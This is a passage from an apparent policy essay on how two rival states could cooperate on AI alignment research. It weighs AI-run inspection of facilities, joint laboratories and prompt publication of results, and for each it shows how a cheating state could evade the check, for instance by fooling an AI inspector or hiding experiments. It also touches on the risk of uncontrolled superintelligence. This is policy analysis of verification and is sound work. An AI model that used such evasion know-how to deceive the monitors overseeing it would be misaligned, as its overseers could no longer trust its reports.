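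Bucknall and colleagues compare risks but do not try to estimate benefits. They also do not rate methods for training models to behave well as an area of cooperation, so their ranking does not cover the research that most resembles RLHF. The ranking does suggest that B could, at little risk, promise to leave alone the development of tools that measure chip use or check declared training runs. B could recognize such work by what the tools do, so it would not have to trust the motives of A's researchers, though they would gain only a narrow protection.

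### Inspection by AI

A human inspector who reads a facility's code may learn how its models work and cannot forget it. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that an AI system could instead read the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. It calls the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

B would learn what it most wants to know, whatever A called the project. But A could keep its real work at another site, or show the inspector harmless code and run something else the next day. A might also learn to fool the inspector. B would not trust an inspector built by A, and A would worry that B would use its own inspector to spy.

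An honest inspector would make mistakes as well. Suppose 2 of 100 facilities are cheating, and the inspector catches 90% of cheats and wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. It would raise about seven alarms, and about two would be real. B couldn't tell which from a bare verdict, so an alarm could justify a closer look but not sabotage. The closer look would probably involve people, so A would again have to worry about its secrets.

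### Joint programmes

States could also run alignment research together. *Superintelligence Strategy* allows for the most ambitious version, a slow, jointly supervised recursion in which states would negotiate how to share the benefits. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more modest possibility, an international computing cluster for safety research that could also be used to test verification tools.

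In a joint programme, B's scientists would see methods and results as they came in. Any capability spillover would reach both sides at about the same time, so A would gain little advantage from it. B still would not know what A was doing at home. A could send its second-best researchers to the joint laboratory and use what they learned in a secret programme whose results it did not share. The more successful the joint work was, the more useful it would be to the secret programme. A joint laboratory would therefore need to be accompanied by limits on chips and training elsewhere.

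Such projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include the United States, Russia and China, is nine years behind schedule. A slow pace would suit a carefully supervised recursion, but it might lead an impatient partner to go ahead alone.

### Publishing the results

Publication requires much less cooperation. If A promptly released its alignment results with the code and data, B could repeat the experiments and adopt any method that proved useful. RLHF and OpenAI's step labels spread through this kind of publication.

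A could still hold back its best results, release them a year late, leave out the settings that made a method work, or not tell B about some experiments at all. If A had to register each experiment before starting it, gaps would be easier to spot. But A could still leave experiments off the register without being caught, unless inspectors could compare it with records of what the chips had done.

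Publication can also conflict with a research ban. The MIRI draft forbids publishing banned research, because a method that every country has could still lead to an uncontrolled superintelligence in any of them. B will therefore want A to publish a spillover only if B fears domination by A more than a loss of control.

The draft's system for reporting accidental discoveries offers a compromise. American and Chinese officials would both learn about a new method, while the companies that might use it would not. Neither government could keep a reported advance secret from the other, but each would have to trust the other not to pass it to its own laboratories.
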